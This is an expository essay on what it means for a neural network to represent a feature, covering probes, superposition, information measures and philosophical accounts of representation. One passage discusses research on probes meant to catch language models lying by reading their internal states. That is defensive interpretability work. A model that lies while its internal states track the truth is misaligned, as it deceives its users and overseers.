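# What it means for a neural network to represent a feature

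## Networks, features and the question of representation

Researchers say that an artificial neural network represents a feature when something inside it stands for a property of its input, such as a curve in an image, a cat in a photograph or the truth of a sentence. They say this constantly but mean different things by it. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen scientists and philosophers observed that some people use "representation" to mean only that a neural response correlates with a stimulus, while others mean an inner model of the world that can run even when the thing it models is absent. They wrote mainly about brains but raised the same doubt about artificial networks, asking what the word "representation" adds to the finding that a network layer responds much as primate cortex does.

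### What a layer computes

A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. In an image classifier the first list holds the brightness of the pixels, and the last holds a score for each kind of object the classifier can name. Every number that a layer produces belongs to one unit, or "neuron". To get a unit's number, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. (Most networks also add a constant to each sum; the example below leaves it out.)

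For example, a layer might have two inputs and two units, A with weights 1 and −1, and B with weights −1 and 1. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sums are 2 − 1 = 1 for A and −2 + 1 = −1 for B. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the layer's output is (1, 0). If the inputs are 1 and 3, the sums are −2 and 2, and the output is (0, 2). Without a non-linear step such as the ReLU, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer of multiplying and adding.

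Training sets a network's weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's answers improve. The weights stay fixed when the trained network runs, but the output of a layer changes with the input. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one input is called an activation pattern.

Just as two numbers give a point in a plane, the activations of a layer's thousand units give a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A direction in this space corresponds to a way of combining the units, in which each activation is multiplied by a fixed number and the results are added. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), a close study of the image classifier InceptionV1, defines a direction as a linear combination of neurons in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case, where all but one of the multipliers are zero.

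Directions matter because a network may encode a property without giving it its own unit. Consider a layer of two units with no ReLU, so that its activations can be negative. A cat in the picture pushes the activations along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a car pushes them along (0.8, −0.6). A cat of strength 5 gives the pattern (3, 4), and a cat and a car together, each of strength 5, give (7, 1). Both units respond to cats and to cars, so neither is a cat unit. But the combination 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 equals 5, the strength of the cat, and adding or removing the car does not change it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point with a rotation. If two properties start on separate units, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both properties without losing any information.

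Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this kind of arrangement linear because the activation pattern is a sum of directions, one for each property, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. The properties are almost certainly complicated, non-linear functions of the pixels or words, and only the step from properties to activations is linear. One reason to expect such arrangements is that the next layer can use them directly. For example, a unit in that layer with the weights 0.6 and 0.8 will respond to cats and ignore cars.

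A plane can hold only two directions at right angles, but many more if they may overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The drawback of this packing, known as superposition, is that a reading along one direction picks up a little of its neighbours. Superposition is one explanation of why single units so often respond to unrelated things.

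### Two meanings of "feature"

The usual vocabulary obscures how such a direction relates to a cat. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, use the word "feature" both for what does the representing, such as the direction, and for what is represented, such as the cat.

Olah and colleagues mostly treat features as something inside the network. They write that features "are connected by weights", and their glossary defines a network's features as directions, often just individual neurons. Yet they also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", which uses the word for something outside the network. Elhage and colleagues tend to treat features as properties of the input. They refer to "features of the input" and give the colour red, a left-facing curve and a dog snout as examples. But when they remark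 that curve detectors turn up reliably in vision models "and so are a feature", they apply the word to part of the network rather than to the curve it detects.

Elhage and colleagues recognised that "feature" was hard to define and considered three definitions. A feature might be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It might be a property that humans can understand, but this would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold relies on but no chemist has yet recognised. Or it might be a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the third definition in mind, but conceded that it was slightly circular and thought it important not to settle on a definition too early. Under all three definitions, a feature is a function or property of the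 input.

A philosopher's blog post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, compares these passages and clarifies them with a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the item in the system that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a unit, a direction, an activation pattern or, more controversially, a set of weights, and the content might be "contains a cat". From here on, "feature" means a property of the input that a network may represent, not the internal item that represents it.

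Distinguishing vehicle from content separates two research questions: which features a network represents, and which parts of it represent them. Olah and colleagues report a unit in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether a shared look might explain this, they generated images that strongly excite the unit. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing subtle in common. The researchers had easily located a candidate vehicle, but its content remained unclear. Content is sometimes in doubt even when a unit responds more consistently. Olah and colleagues say that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

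Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine-learning papers sometimes use "representation" for any intermediate activation pattern, whether or not it clearly functions to encode anything. In this loose sense, every hidden layer of every network is a representation by definition, so there is nothing to discover. The claim that a network represents *cats* uses the word in a stronger sense.

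### Probes, interventions and bits

Researchers test such claims mainly with two tools. One is the probe, a small model trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a probe to each of many layers. Their probes compute softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activation pattern, *W* and *b* are the probe's weights and constants, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to one. For a yes-or-no feature, a linear probe amounts to a direction and a cut-off. In the example of the cat and the car, it could classify an input as a cat whenever the reading along (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 2.5. Researchers then score the probe on inputs that were not used to train it. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it.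 On ResNet-50, another image classifier, their probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer in their table.

In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an internal state, lets the later layers run and compares the output with what it would have been without the change. In the pattern (7, 1), for instance, one can subtract the cat's share, (3, 4), and leave the car's share, (4, −3). If the classifier's score for "cat" then collapses and its score for "car" stays the same, the later layers were using the cat's direction.

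Entropy and mutual information, two quantities from information theory, make "carries information about" precise. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. If the variable's possible values have probabilities *p*, its entropy in bits is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time has about 0.88 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For a feature *Z* and an activation pattern *h*, it is *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*), where *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *h* is known.

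Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result. A friend who is always right supplies 1 bit of information. A friend who is right nine times in ten, whichever way the coin fell, leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty and so supplies about 0.53. A friend who guesses at random supplies none. A friend who always lies supplies a full bit, because the listener can reverse the report. Mutual information measures how closely two things are related, but not whether either is right about the other.

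Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, stresses that mutual information is a property of a whole range of inputs and the activation patterns they produce, so it makes no sense to ask how much mutual information there is between cats and a single pattern. Processing also cannot increase mutual information. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of the savannah and the question of whether it shows a lion, which has at most one bit of answer. No layer can hold more information about the lion than the pixels did, but later layers can put that information into a form that a simple reader can use. To illustrate this, they printed an image file as a page of hexadecimal code beside the picture of the lion. The code contains more information than the picture, but a person who had only the code would not quickly recognize the lion.

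### One unit and many cats

Suppose an image classifier is tested on 1,000 photographs, half of which contain a cat. One unit in a late layer is active for 450 of the 500 cat photographs and 50 of the 500 others. By the same calculation as for the friend who is right nine times in ten, the unit carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a photograph contains a cat. Does the unit represent cats?

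The numbers are consistent with several explanations. The unit might respond to fur, pointed ears, or the sofas on which people photograph their pets. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation one of cats "rather than *dogs* or *cat-shaped things*". Perhaps no later layer uses the unit's activation. More photographs would rule out some of these possibilities, but they would not show which fact about the unit makes it a representation, and accounts of representation disagree on that question.

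One view is that a unit represents cats if it has a stable, invariant relation to them within the computation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find three other views in the literature of neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. The least restrictive requires only that the unit carry information about cats. A stricter one requires that the information be relevant to the system's task and in a form that later steps could easily read. The strictest also requires that the rest of the network use it. Baker and colleagues do not choose among the three, because each suits a different kind of research. Harding adds the requirement that the state be able to misrepresent, so that when the unit is active for a raccoon, this counts as an error and not as a correct report of "cat or raccoon". On a historical view, the unit represents whatever training shaped it to respond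 to. On a structural view, representation depends on whether relations among the network's states mirror relations among the things they are about. On a more pragmatic view, the unit represents cats if describing it that way helps to explain what the classifier gets right and wrong.

These answers can conflict for the same unit. Under the broadest notion that Baker and colleagues describe, 0.53 bits of mutual information would be enough for the unit to represent the feature, provided the correlation is not spurious. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) holds that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having a state that represents it, meaning a state that plays its role in the system because of what it is about.

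Anyone who uses a probe to learn what a model is tracking takes a position, knowingly or not, on whether a state represents something just by carrying information about it, or only if the model also uses that information. Williams and colleagues describe the hope that probes will catch language models in deception by comparing what a model "believes" with what it says. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that such probes generalised poorly, and that a state which carries information about truth is not a belief until someone shows that the system uses it. A successful probe has found a representation if carrying information is enough, but only a candidate if use is also necessary. Shi and colleagues grade claims about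 features at six levels of strength, placing a successful probe near the bottom and reserving a place near the top for evidence from interventions.

The difference shows up when someone acts on a probe's result. Harding imagines a language model that, in "The doctor told the patient he was unwell", takes "he" to mean the doctor but would take "she" to mean the patient. A natural hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. An engineer might train a probe to recover "male" from the activations at the word "doctor", then delete the information the probe used. If the later layers never used that information, the probe's accuracy will drop to chance, but the model will assign the pronouns as before.

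## The weak view, on which a stable invariant relation is enough

On the weakest view of representation, a state represents a feature if a stable invariant relation links the two within a computation. Harding imagines an engineer who trains a probe that recovers "male" from the activations at the word "doctor". On this view, the activations represent the doctor as male because they stand in a reliable relation to that feature, as the probe's success shows, even though the later layers never use the information.

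Researchers tend to work with this view without spelling it out. Balduzzi (2015), in *Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning*, complained that the field had no formal definition of a representation and that researchers "know them when they see them". Achille and Soatto (2017) come closest to a standard definition in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They call *z* a representation of the input *x* if *z* is a stochastic function of *x*, meaning that *x* determines how probable each value of *z* is. In an ordinary layer, each input gives one value probability 1 and all the others probability 0. Read literally, the definition also includes a unit that produces random noise unaffected by the input.

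### Three levels

Baker and colleagues exclude the noisy unit by requiring a state to depend statistically on what it represents. This requirement is Level 1, the least restrictive of their three views. Level 2 requires that the information the state carries be usable, and Level 3 requires that it actually be used. At Level 1, any non-constant function of some data represents that data, so a hidden layer, for example, represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious the person is.

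Level 2 requires that information be both relevant to the task and easy to read, and information can meet one requirement without the other. A rat looking for the way through a maze may have a brain state from which the texture of the walls is easy to read, but the texture does not help the rat find its way. The retina's output carries information about which objects are in view, which matters for many tasks, but the brain must process that output much further before the information is easy to read.

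Not everything that counts at Level 2 clearly counts at Level 1. When a mouse's brain runs through a route the mouse has never taken, the activity may help the mouse with a future task and so count at Level 2. But the activity carries no information about where the mouse is now, and it is unclear what sensory data it would be a function of, so it fits Level 1 poorly.

### The case for a minimal definition

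One reason to stop at Level 1 is that a researcher can test its claims with only a set of inputs and the activation patterns they produce. Level 2 claims also depend on how someone describes the task. Wall texture is useless to the rat if its task is to get through the maze, but it may be useful if the task is to find food, because the rat may be able to climb a rough wall. Researchers can agree on whether a state varies with the texture much sooner than they can agree on which description of the task is right. If the state does not vary with the texture, there is little point in calling it a representation of texture.

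A minimal definition is also convenient for mathematics. Achille and Soatto consider a layer *z*, an input *x* and a label *y* that the network has to predict. They call the layer sufficient if it holds as much information about the label as the input does, and minimal if it holds as little about the input as a sufficient layer can. A nuisance *n* is anything that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label, such as the lighting in a photograph when the task is to name the animal. They prove that for any sufficient layer

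*I*(*z*; *n*) ≤ *I*(*z*; *x*) − *I*(*x*; *y*).

For example, if a photograph holds 1 bit of information about its label and a sufficient layer holds 5 bits about the photograph, then at most 4 bits can concern the lighting. If training reduces the 5 bits to 1, the layer can no longer hold information about the lighting. So a network that discards information the task does not need can become insensitive to nuisances that nobody listed in advance.

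The theorem holds whether or not *z* really represents anything. Baker and colleagues count this as a merit of Level 1, because people can study the properties of representations without first agreeing on what they are. But it also means that one could replace "representation" with "function" throughout the theorem and lose nothing, so anyone who wants "representation" to add something will need a different argument.

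That argument might come from how scientists talk. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) call the engineering sense of "representation" useful and well motivated. They see some continuity with the philosophical sense, since in both a state stands for or carries information about something else. Brain scientists can be just as liberal with the word. In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga (2016) cites Ryder's observation that neuroscientists often speak of a representation just when they have found a neural detector for some kind of stimulus. Artiga also quotes a textbook that calls the firing rates of the receptors in both eyes the first representation in the visual system.

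Artiga defends this usage by appealing to biological function, which the weak view does not require. On Artiga's account, a detector state represents something because one mechanism has the biological function of producing it and another has the function of responding to it. In a stickleback, for example, a rival's red belly triggers a brain state that sets off an attack, and natural selection shaped both the mechanism that produces the state and the one that responds to it. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga adds that treating detectors as representations helps to explain behaviour and guides research. These arguments support counting many simple states as representations, but they do not show that a correlation is enough.

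A survey of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers also counts against equating carrying information with representing. Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation in the Neural and Psychological Sciences”*, report that respondents were more willing to say that a brain state "responds" to a stimulus or "carries information" about it than that it "represents" it. They were undecided, on average, about "represents". If they had taken the terms to mean the same thing, their answers should have matched. However, telling respondents that the brain state had a function did not make them more willing to call it a representation, which is awkward for stricter accounts that rely on function. The weak view is best taken as a proposal about how to use the word "represent", and its success depends on what counts as "stable" and "invariant".

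### Two senses of "invariant"

In one sense, a relation is invariant if the same function takes inputs to internal states every time the computation runs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) gives this idea a standard notation. It splits a network at layer *L* into a "representation map", which takes each input to its activation pattern at that layer, and a "task map", which takes the activation pattern to the output. The representation map is just the first *L* layers applied in order:

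*R*<sub>*L*</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>*L*</sub>(… *f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*))).

When a deterministic network is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, the same photograph always produces exactly the same activations. Every unit in such a network therefore has a fixed mapping from inputs to activations, and it had one before training began, when the weights were random.

On Balduzzi's account, such a mapping is enough for meaning but not for representation. Balduzzi defines the meaning of a function's output as the set of inputs that produce it. For a ReLU unit with two inputs and the weights 1 and −1, an output of 1 means that the first input exceeds the second by exactly 1, and an output of 0 means that the first input is no larger than the second. Every function sorts its inputs in this way, so every function has a semantics. But Balduzzi reserves the word "representation"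 for functions that are local solutions to an optimisation problem, which roughly means that no small change to the weights would improve the network's score on its objective. An untrained network therefore has a semantics but no representations. This definition is stricter than Level 1, and it treats the function itself as the representation, whereas others would apply the term to an activation pattern that the function produces.

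The fixed mapping also links the unit to whole inputs, and "contains a cat" is only one property of an input. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) treats both the feature and the activation pattern as functions of the input. One function maps a photograph to "cat" or "no cat", and the other maps it to a list of numbers. Both functions can be fixed and still be unrelated. Two photographs of cats differ in thousands of pixels, and a unit may respond to them quite differently. Whether its activation correlates with the presence of a cat depends on a whole collection of photographs, and may differ from one collection to another.

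In the other sense of "invariant", a state that correlates with cats should depend only on whether there is a cat. Many units fail this test. In the earlier example of the cat and the car, neither unit is invariant to cars, but the reading along the cat direction is.

This sense also helps explain what a network gains from having many layers. Processing cannot add information about cats, but it can increase invariance. Achille and Soatto prove that if a chain of layers ends in a sufficient one, that last layer is less sensitive to nuisances than the layers before it. The brain's visual system seems to work similarly. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) note in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that a sophisticated model can already decode an object's category from early visual areas, but groups of neurons don't respond to the category regardless of the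 object's orientation until further along, in the inferotemporal cortex.

The weak view requires the state to vary with the feature of interest and, when that feature is held fixed, with nothing else. Invariance alone is not enough, because a unit stuck at zero is invariant to lighting, position and everything else, including the feature itself.

### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Pohl and colleagues provide measures for both halves of this requirement, developed for neurons, but the formulas work just as well for the units of a network. They also discuss functionality (whether the rest of the system uses the information), which the weak view leaves out. Let *s* be the feature of interest, *r* the response that might represent it, and *n* some other feature. As before, a vertical bar means "given".

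Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes:

*I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*).

Specificity divides the same mutual information by the entropy of the response, which gives the share of the response's variation that the feature explains:

*I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*).

Invariance concerns the variation that is left over once the feature is known. It is 1 if the other feature explains none of this remainder and 0 if it explains all of it:

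1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*).

The first two measures also have conditional forms, which hold the other feature fixed. Conditional sensitivity is *I*(*s*; *r* | *n*) / *H*(*s* | *n*), and conditional specificity is *I*(*s*; *r* | *n*) / *H*(*r* | *n*). They show whether the response still goes with cats among photographs that are alike in the other respect. All five measures run from 0 to 1. (In medical testing, "sensitivity" and "specificity" mean the rates at which a test correctly detects and correctly rules out a condition, which are different quantities.)

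Suppose that in a collection of 100 photographs, 40 show a cat indoors, 10 show a cat outdoors, 10 show an indoor scene with no cat and 40 show an outdoor scene with no cat. Cats and indoor settings are correlated, as they are in many people's photographs.

Unit A is active when there is a cat and inactive otherwise, but it is wrong at random 10 per cent of the time. It is active for 45 of the 50 cat photographs and 5 of the others. Like the earlier classifier unit with the same error rate, it provides about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell whether there is a cat, so its sensitivity is 0.53. Its invariance to the setting is 1, because it is active for 90 per cent of the cat photographs both indoors and outdoors.

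Unit B is active when the scene is indoors, whether or not it contains a cat. Yet a probe that guessed "cat" whenever B was active would classify 80 of the 100 photographs correctly, namely the 40 indoor scenes with cats and the 40 outdoor scenes without them. B's sensitivity to cats is 0.28. Its invariance to the setting is 0, because the setting accounts for all the variation in B's activation among the cat photographs. Its conditional sensitivity is also 0. B is active for all 50 indoor photographs, so it doesn't help pick out the 40 with cats.

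We can add a unit C that takes a different value for each of the four kinds of photograph. The first unit in the cat-and-car layer was like this, with a value of 0 for neither, 3 for only a cat, 4 for only a car and 7 for both.

| | Unit A: cats, with random errors | Unit B: indoor scenes | Unit C: a value for each combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy at predicting cats | 90% | 80% | 100% |
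| Sensitivity to cats | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Specificity to cats | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Invariance to the setting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional sensitivity, given the setting | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional specificity, given the setting | 0.43 | undefined | 1 |

By accuracy alone, B seems only slightly worse than A. Invariance separates A from B but gives B and C the same score, although C reveals the presence of a cat every time and B tracks only the setting. Conditional sensitivity separates B from C. A supporter of the weak view therefore has to decide whether C represents cats. It does not if representing cats requires invariance. If conditional sensitivity is enough, C represents cats and the setting together, and only B fails to represent cats. The second requirement seems better, at least for single units, because networks often spread a feature over several units that each respond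 to other things too. The invariance may then belong to a direction across those units.

A unit can be invariant in this sense and still carry information about the other feature. A is active for 37 of the 50 indoor photographs and 13 of the 50 outdoor ones, so someone could use it to guess the setting and be right 74 per cent of the time. A is still invariant to the setting, because it varies with the setting only through the presence of cats. Achille and Soatto use a stricter formula, on which a layer is invariant to *n* only if *I*(*z*; *n*) = 0, and A would fail it. But they apply it only to nuisances that are independent of the task, and the setting in this collection is not a nuisance in their sense when the task is to find cats.

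In defining Level 1, Baker and colleagues specify that the statistical dependence "must not be spurious". B meets this condition if "spurious" means only that the correlation arose by chance in a small sample, since the link between cats and indoor scenes may hold in millions of photographs. If the word also covers correlations that arise through a third feature, B fails, and Level 1 is stricter than it first appears. Even the first reading can exclude many correlations. Landau and Keren describe work by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations between activations and the properties that researchers look for. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared.

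### How the scores depend on the features measured

The invariance formula is undefined for a perfect detector. Imagine a unit that is active for every photograph with a cat and for no others. Once we know whether there is a cat, no uncertainty about the unit remains, so *H*(*r* | *s*) is zero and the formula requires dividing zero by zero. One could stipulate a score of 1, because there is no leftover variation for another feature to explain. But the same rule would give a score of 1 to a unit that never changes, so sensitivity would still be needed to rule that unit out. B's conditional specificity is undefined for a similar reason, because B has no variation left once the setting is known.

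A larger difficulty is that a score covers only the features someone thought to measure. A's errors were random by stipulation, but a frozen deterministic network has no source of randomness. If one of its units behaves like A, something in the photographs must cause the errors. Suppose A goes wrong exactly when a photograph is blurred, and a tenth of the photographs in each of the four groups are blurred. Then blur explains everything about A's output that the presence of a cat does not, and A's invariance to blur is 0, even though the unit has not changed and its invariance to the setting is still 1.

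This holds quite generally for deterministic networks. Pohl and colleagues give an equivalent form of the invariance score, *H*(*r* | *n*, *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*). Let *s* be whether the photograph contains a cat, and let *n* be everything else about it. Then *n* and *s* together determine the photograph, and the photograph determines the activation *r*, so the numerator is zero and every unit whose score is defined scores 0. No unit can therefore score 1 for invariance to everything else, and a claim that a unit is "invariant" makes sense only with a list of the features to which it is invariant.

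Leaving a feature off the list can also make a unit look better than it is. Pohl and colleagues imagine looking for a brain response to ripeness using a variety of apple in which the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. A response to colour will pass as a response to ripeness if the analysis omits colour. They suggest using a variety whose apples can be ripe while still green, so that colour and ripeness vary independently. Similarly, one could rebalance the photographs to have 25 of each kind. B's sensitivity to cats would fall to 0, and A's would stay at 0.53. This works for the confounding features that a researcher suspects.

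### Which feature, and read by whom?

Even a complete list would not determine which feature a unit represents. If A is wrong on all the blurred photographs and no others, it is active for sharp photographs with a cat and blurred photographs without one. If that combination counts as a feature, A's sensitivity to it is 1, compared with 0.53 for cats. By the measures alone, the combination fits A better than "cat" does, with no errors. One can always construct such a feature by adding a unit's errors to its content. This is one reason critics accuse the weak view of pan-representationalism, the unwanted result that nearly everything counts as a representation.

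Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren take it to show that covariance alone does not determine content. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an internet forum, suggests that interpretability researchers are repeating the history of philosophers such as Fred Dretske, who also began with correlations and information and then had to explain how a state could be wrong. In the dialogue's example, a neural state that correlates with pictures of the actress Halle Berry also occurs for a picture of an impersonator. Intuitively the second case is an error, but on a purely informational account the state just means "Halle Berry or an impersonator".

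Someone could reply that only some functions of the input count as features. An appendix to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a feature as a unit of data that is useful for future computations. That might exclude "a cat in a sharp photograph or no cat in a blurred one", but only by appealing to usefulness, which the weak view was meant to avoid.

Another reply keeps the weak view but takes the stable relation to hold between an activation pattern and what someone can recover from it. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) contrasts this informational view with a causal one, on which an activation pattern *h* represents the input that produced it. On the informational view, one first fixes a readout π, a procedure that takes any activation pattern and returns a value. Then *h* represents *s* if and only if π(*h*) = *s*, whatever produced *h*.

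The two views can differ widely on which activation patterns represent an image. Onoo and colleagues added random noise to the activation patterns that images produced in trained networks. As their readout, they searched for an image whose own activation pattern came closest to the altered one. They measured the difference between two patterns, or two images, as 1 minus the correlation between them. In the lower to middle layers of the image classifier VGG19, they could move a pattern by 0.7 on this scale and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original. On the causal view, only the pattern that an image produces at a given layer represents it, while on the readout view a large region of activation space does, including patterns far from that one.

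This definition allows a representation to be wrong without appealing to training history or use. If the readout is a person's report, and the person sees a rope but reports a snake, then the brain state represents a snake and misrepresents the scene. To exclude trivial cases, Onoo and colleagues also require that the system and its readout be correct on at least two inputs with different true values.

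Unit B meets that condition for cats. If the readout is "active means cat", it gives the correct answer for a cat on a sofa and for an empty field, so B represents cats and misrepresents 20 of the 100 photographs. If the readout is "active means indoors", B represents the setting and makes no errors. The definition accepts both readouts. In the rope case, the person's own report is an obvious choice of readout, but there is no such report for a unit in the middle of a network. A researcher who does not want to choose a readout for that unit has to look at what the later layers do with its activation.

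## The objection that everything becomes a representation

Critics of the weak view object that stable relations are so common that nearly everything would count as a representation. Their argument goes like this:

1. If a stable invariant relation links a state to a feature, the state represents the feature. (This is the weak view.)
2. Such relations hold almost everywhere. Heart rate rises with excitement, leaves grow according to the sunlight they have had, and every effect depends on its cause.
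3. So heart rate represents excitement, leaves represent past sunlight, and every effect represents its cause.
4. But most of these things are not representations.
5. Even if they were, a notion that applies everywhere would explain nothing about neural networks in particular.
6. So the weak view is either false or useless.

Premises 4 and 5 are separate complaints. Baker and colleagues already accept that heart rate represents excitement at Level 1, their least restrictive notion, so the example alone won't persuade them. They would still need to answer the charge that the notion explains nothing.

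An untrained network is a harder case than a leaf. Like a trained network, it has a fixed mapping from inputs to activations, although people usually think that a network gets its representations from training. In the earlier collection of 100 photographs, 40 of the 50 with cats are indoors and 40 of the 50 without cats are outdoors. Suppose that 80 per cent of the indoor photographs and 20 per cent of the outdoor ones are dim, whether or not they show a cat. Suppose also that the untrained network's random weights happen to make one unit, D, active only for dim photographs.

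D is active for 34 of the 50 cat photographs and 16 of the 50 others. Its sensitivity to cats is about 0.10, compared with 0.53 for unit A, the cat detector that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The relation is weak but stable, because the weights don't change and people keep photographing their cats indoors. If any stable relation is enough for representation, D represents cats.

### Relations inside a computation

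The quickest reply is that the weak view applies only to relations within a computation, and a leaf does not compute anything. On this reply, premise 2 is true but irrelevant, since most of the world's stable relations are not part of a computation. The reply also excludes tree rings from counting as representations, though some philosophers think they carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them.

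Limiting representation to systems that compute answers the objection only if there is a principled way to tell which systems compute. Egan (2020), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, gives a very general condition for addition. The system's physical states must map to numbers in such a way that the states for any two numbers cause the state for their sum. If any mapping will do, a great many systems may meet this condition, and Putnam and Searle argued that nearly everything does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, propose a causal test instead. A system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, so that intervening on the algorithm's variables has effects that match those of intervening on the corresponding parts of the system.

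But even a perfect account of computation would not exclude D. An untrained network multiplies, adds and applies its ReLUs exactly as a trained one does, and nobody doubts that it is computing. Such an account may also fail to exclude heart rate, because the nervous system monitors and adjusts it, and many scientists describe the nervous system as a computer. So this reply excludes the leaves but does not separate trained networks from untrained ones.

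### The job of a representation

Premise 4 is the claim that heart rates, leaves and the like are not representations. The philosopher William Ramsey has done the most to explain why we should believe it. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, introduces Ramsey's idea with a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. When asked how, the physiologist describes the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that regulate them. This may explain filtering well, but it gives no reason to call anything in the kidney a representation. Ramsey thinks that theories of the mind must give such a reason, a requirement known as the job description challenge. They must show that the states they call representations do a recognisably representational job, and explain in mechanical terms how they do it.

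Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, uses driftwood on an empty beach to illustrate the idea that a representation has a job. The wood may happen to lie in the shape of a map to a nearby lake, but it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. In this respect a representation is like a hammer or a doorstop. But nobody sits inside a brain or a network to read the map, so a theory has to explain what it means for a mere mechanism to use a state as a representation.

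Morgan reports that Ramsey is guided by three features of the ordinary notion of representation. A representation is about something, it can misrepresent, and what it is about affects what it causes. For example, I will say hello to someone I take for a friend, but not if I take the same person for an enemy.

Egan draws five conditions on a theory of mental representation from Ramsey's book:

- Representations should work enough like clear cases, such as sentences and maps.
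- Their content should be causally relevant to their role in cognition.
- The theory should not imply pan-representationalism.
- It should not presuppose abilities such as understanding, which representations are supposed to help explain.
- It should not explain representation away, for example by reducing it to a "mere causal relay".

The condition against pan-representationalism cannot prove premise 4, because it more or less restates the premise. Anyone who accepts that leaves represent sunlight will reject the condition. The first two conditions are more useful to the critic. D's activation affects the next layer in the same way whether we describe D as responding to cats, to indoor scenes or to dim light, so it is hard to see how content about cats could matter to what D does.

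Ramsey uses the job description challenge against detectors, or "receptors", meaning states that are counted as representations because something reliably sets them off. According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* (2018), Ramsey holds that the same notion justifies attributing representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the prey-detecting mechanism of the Venus flytrap. Morgan adds the metal strip in a thermostat, antibodies, and the infrared sensor in an automatic tap. The sensor turns the water on, as the handle does on an ordinary tap, and saying that it "recognises" hands adds nothing to the explanation of how the tap works.

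Ramsey also applies the argument to neural networks, and it applies to trained units as much as untrained ones. A cat photograph activates unit A, which raises the score for "cat". On this argument, A is no more a representation than the sensor in the tap is.

One answer comes from Dretske, who required a detector to have a function. On this account, a state represents bugs only if evolution or learning gave the state its role in the system because it responds to bugs. This excludes a broken window, which depends on the rock that broke it but has no such role. It also excludes D, because neither evolution nor learning selected its random weights for a role.

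Ramsey thinks that even this is too weak. Someone might plant a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. The planter relies on the shadow's dependence on the sun's position, but uses the shadow to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is. If someone used the same shadow as a sundial, it would represent the time.

Morgan replies that Ramsey's argument shows only that a detector with a function needs something more to be a representation, and a particular detector might have it. For example, fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat. These neurons could still inform the fly about where the heat is, just as a weather report is still informative when someone uses it to decide whether to take an umbrella. Morgan concedes that this is not yet a reason to think that the neurons do represent anything.

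### Shared structure, plants and degrees

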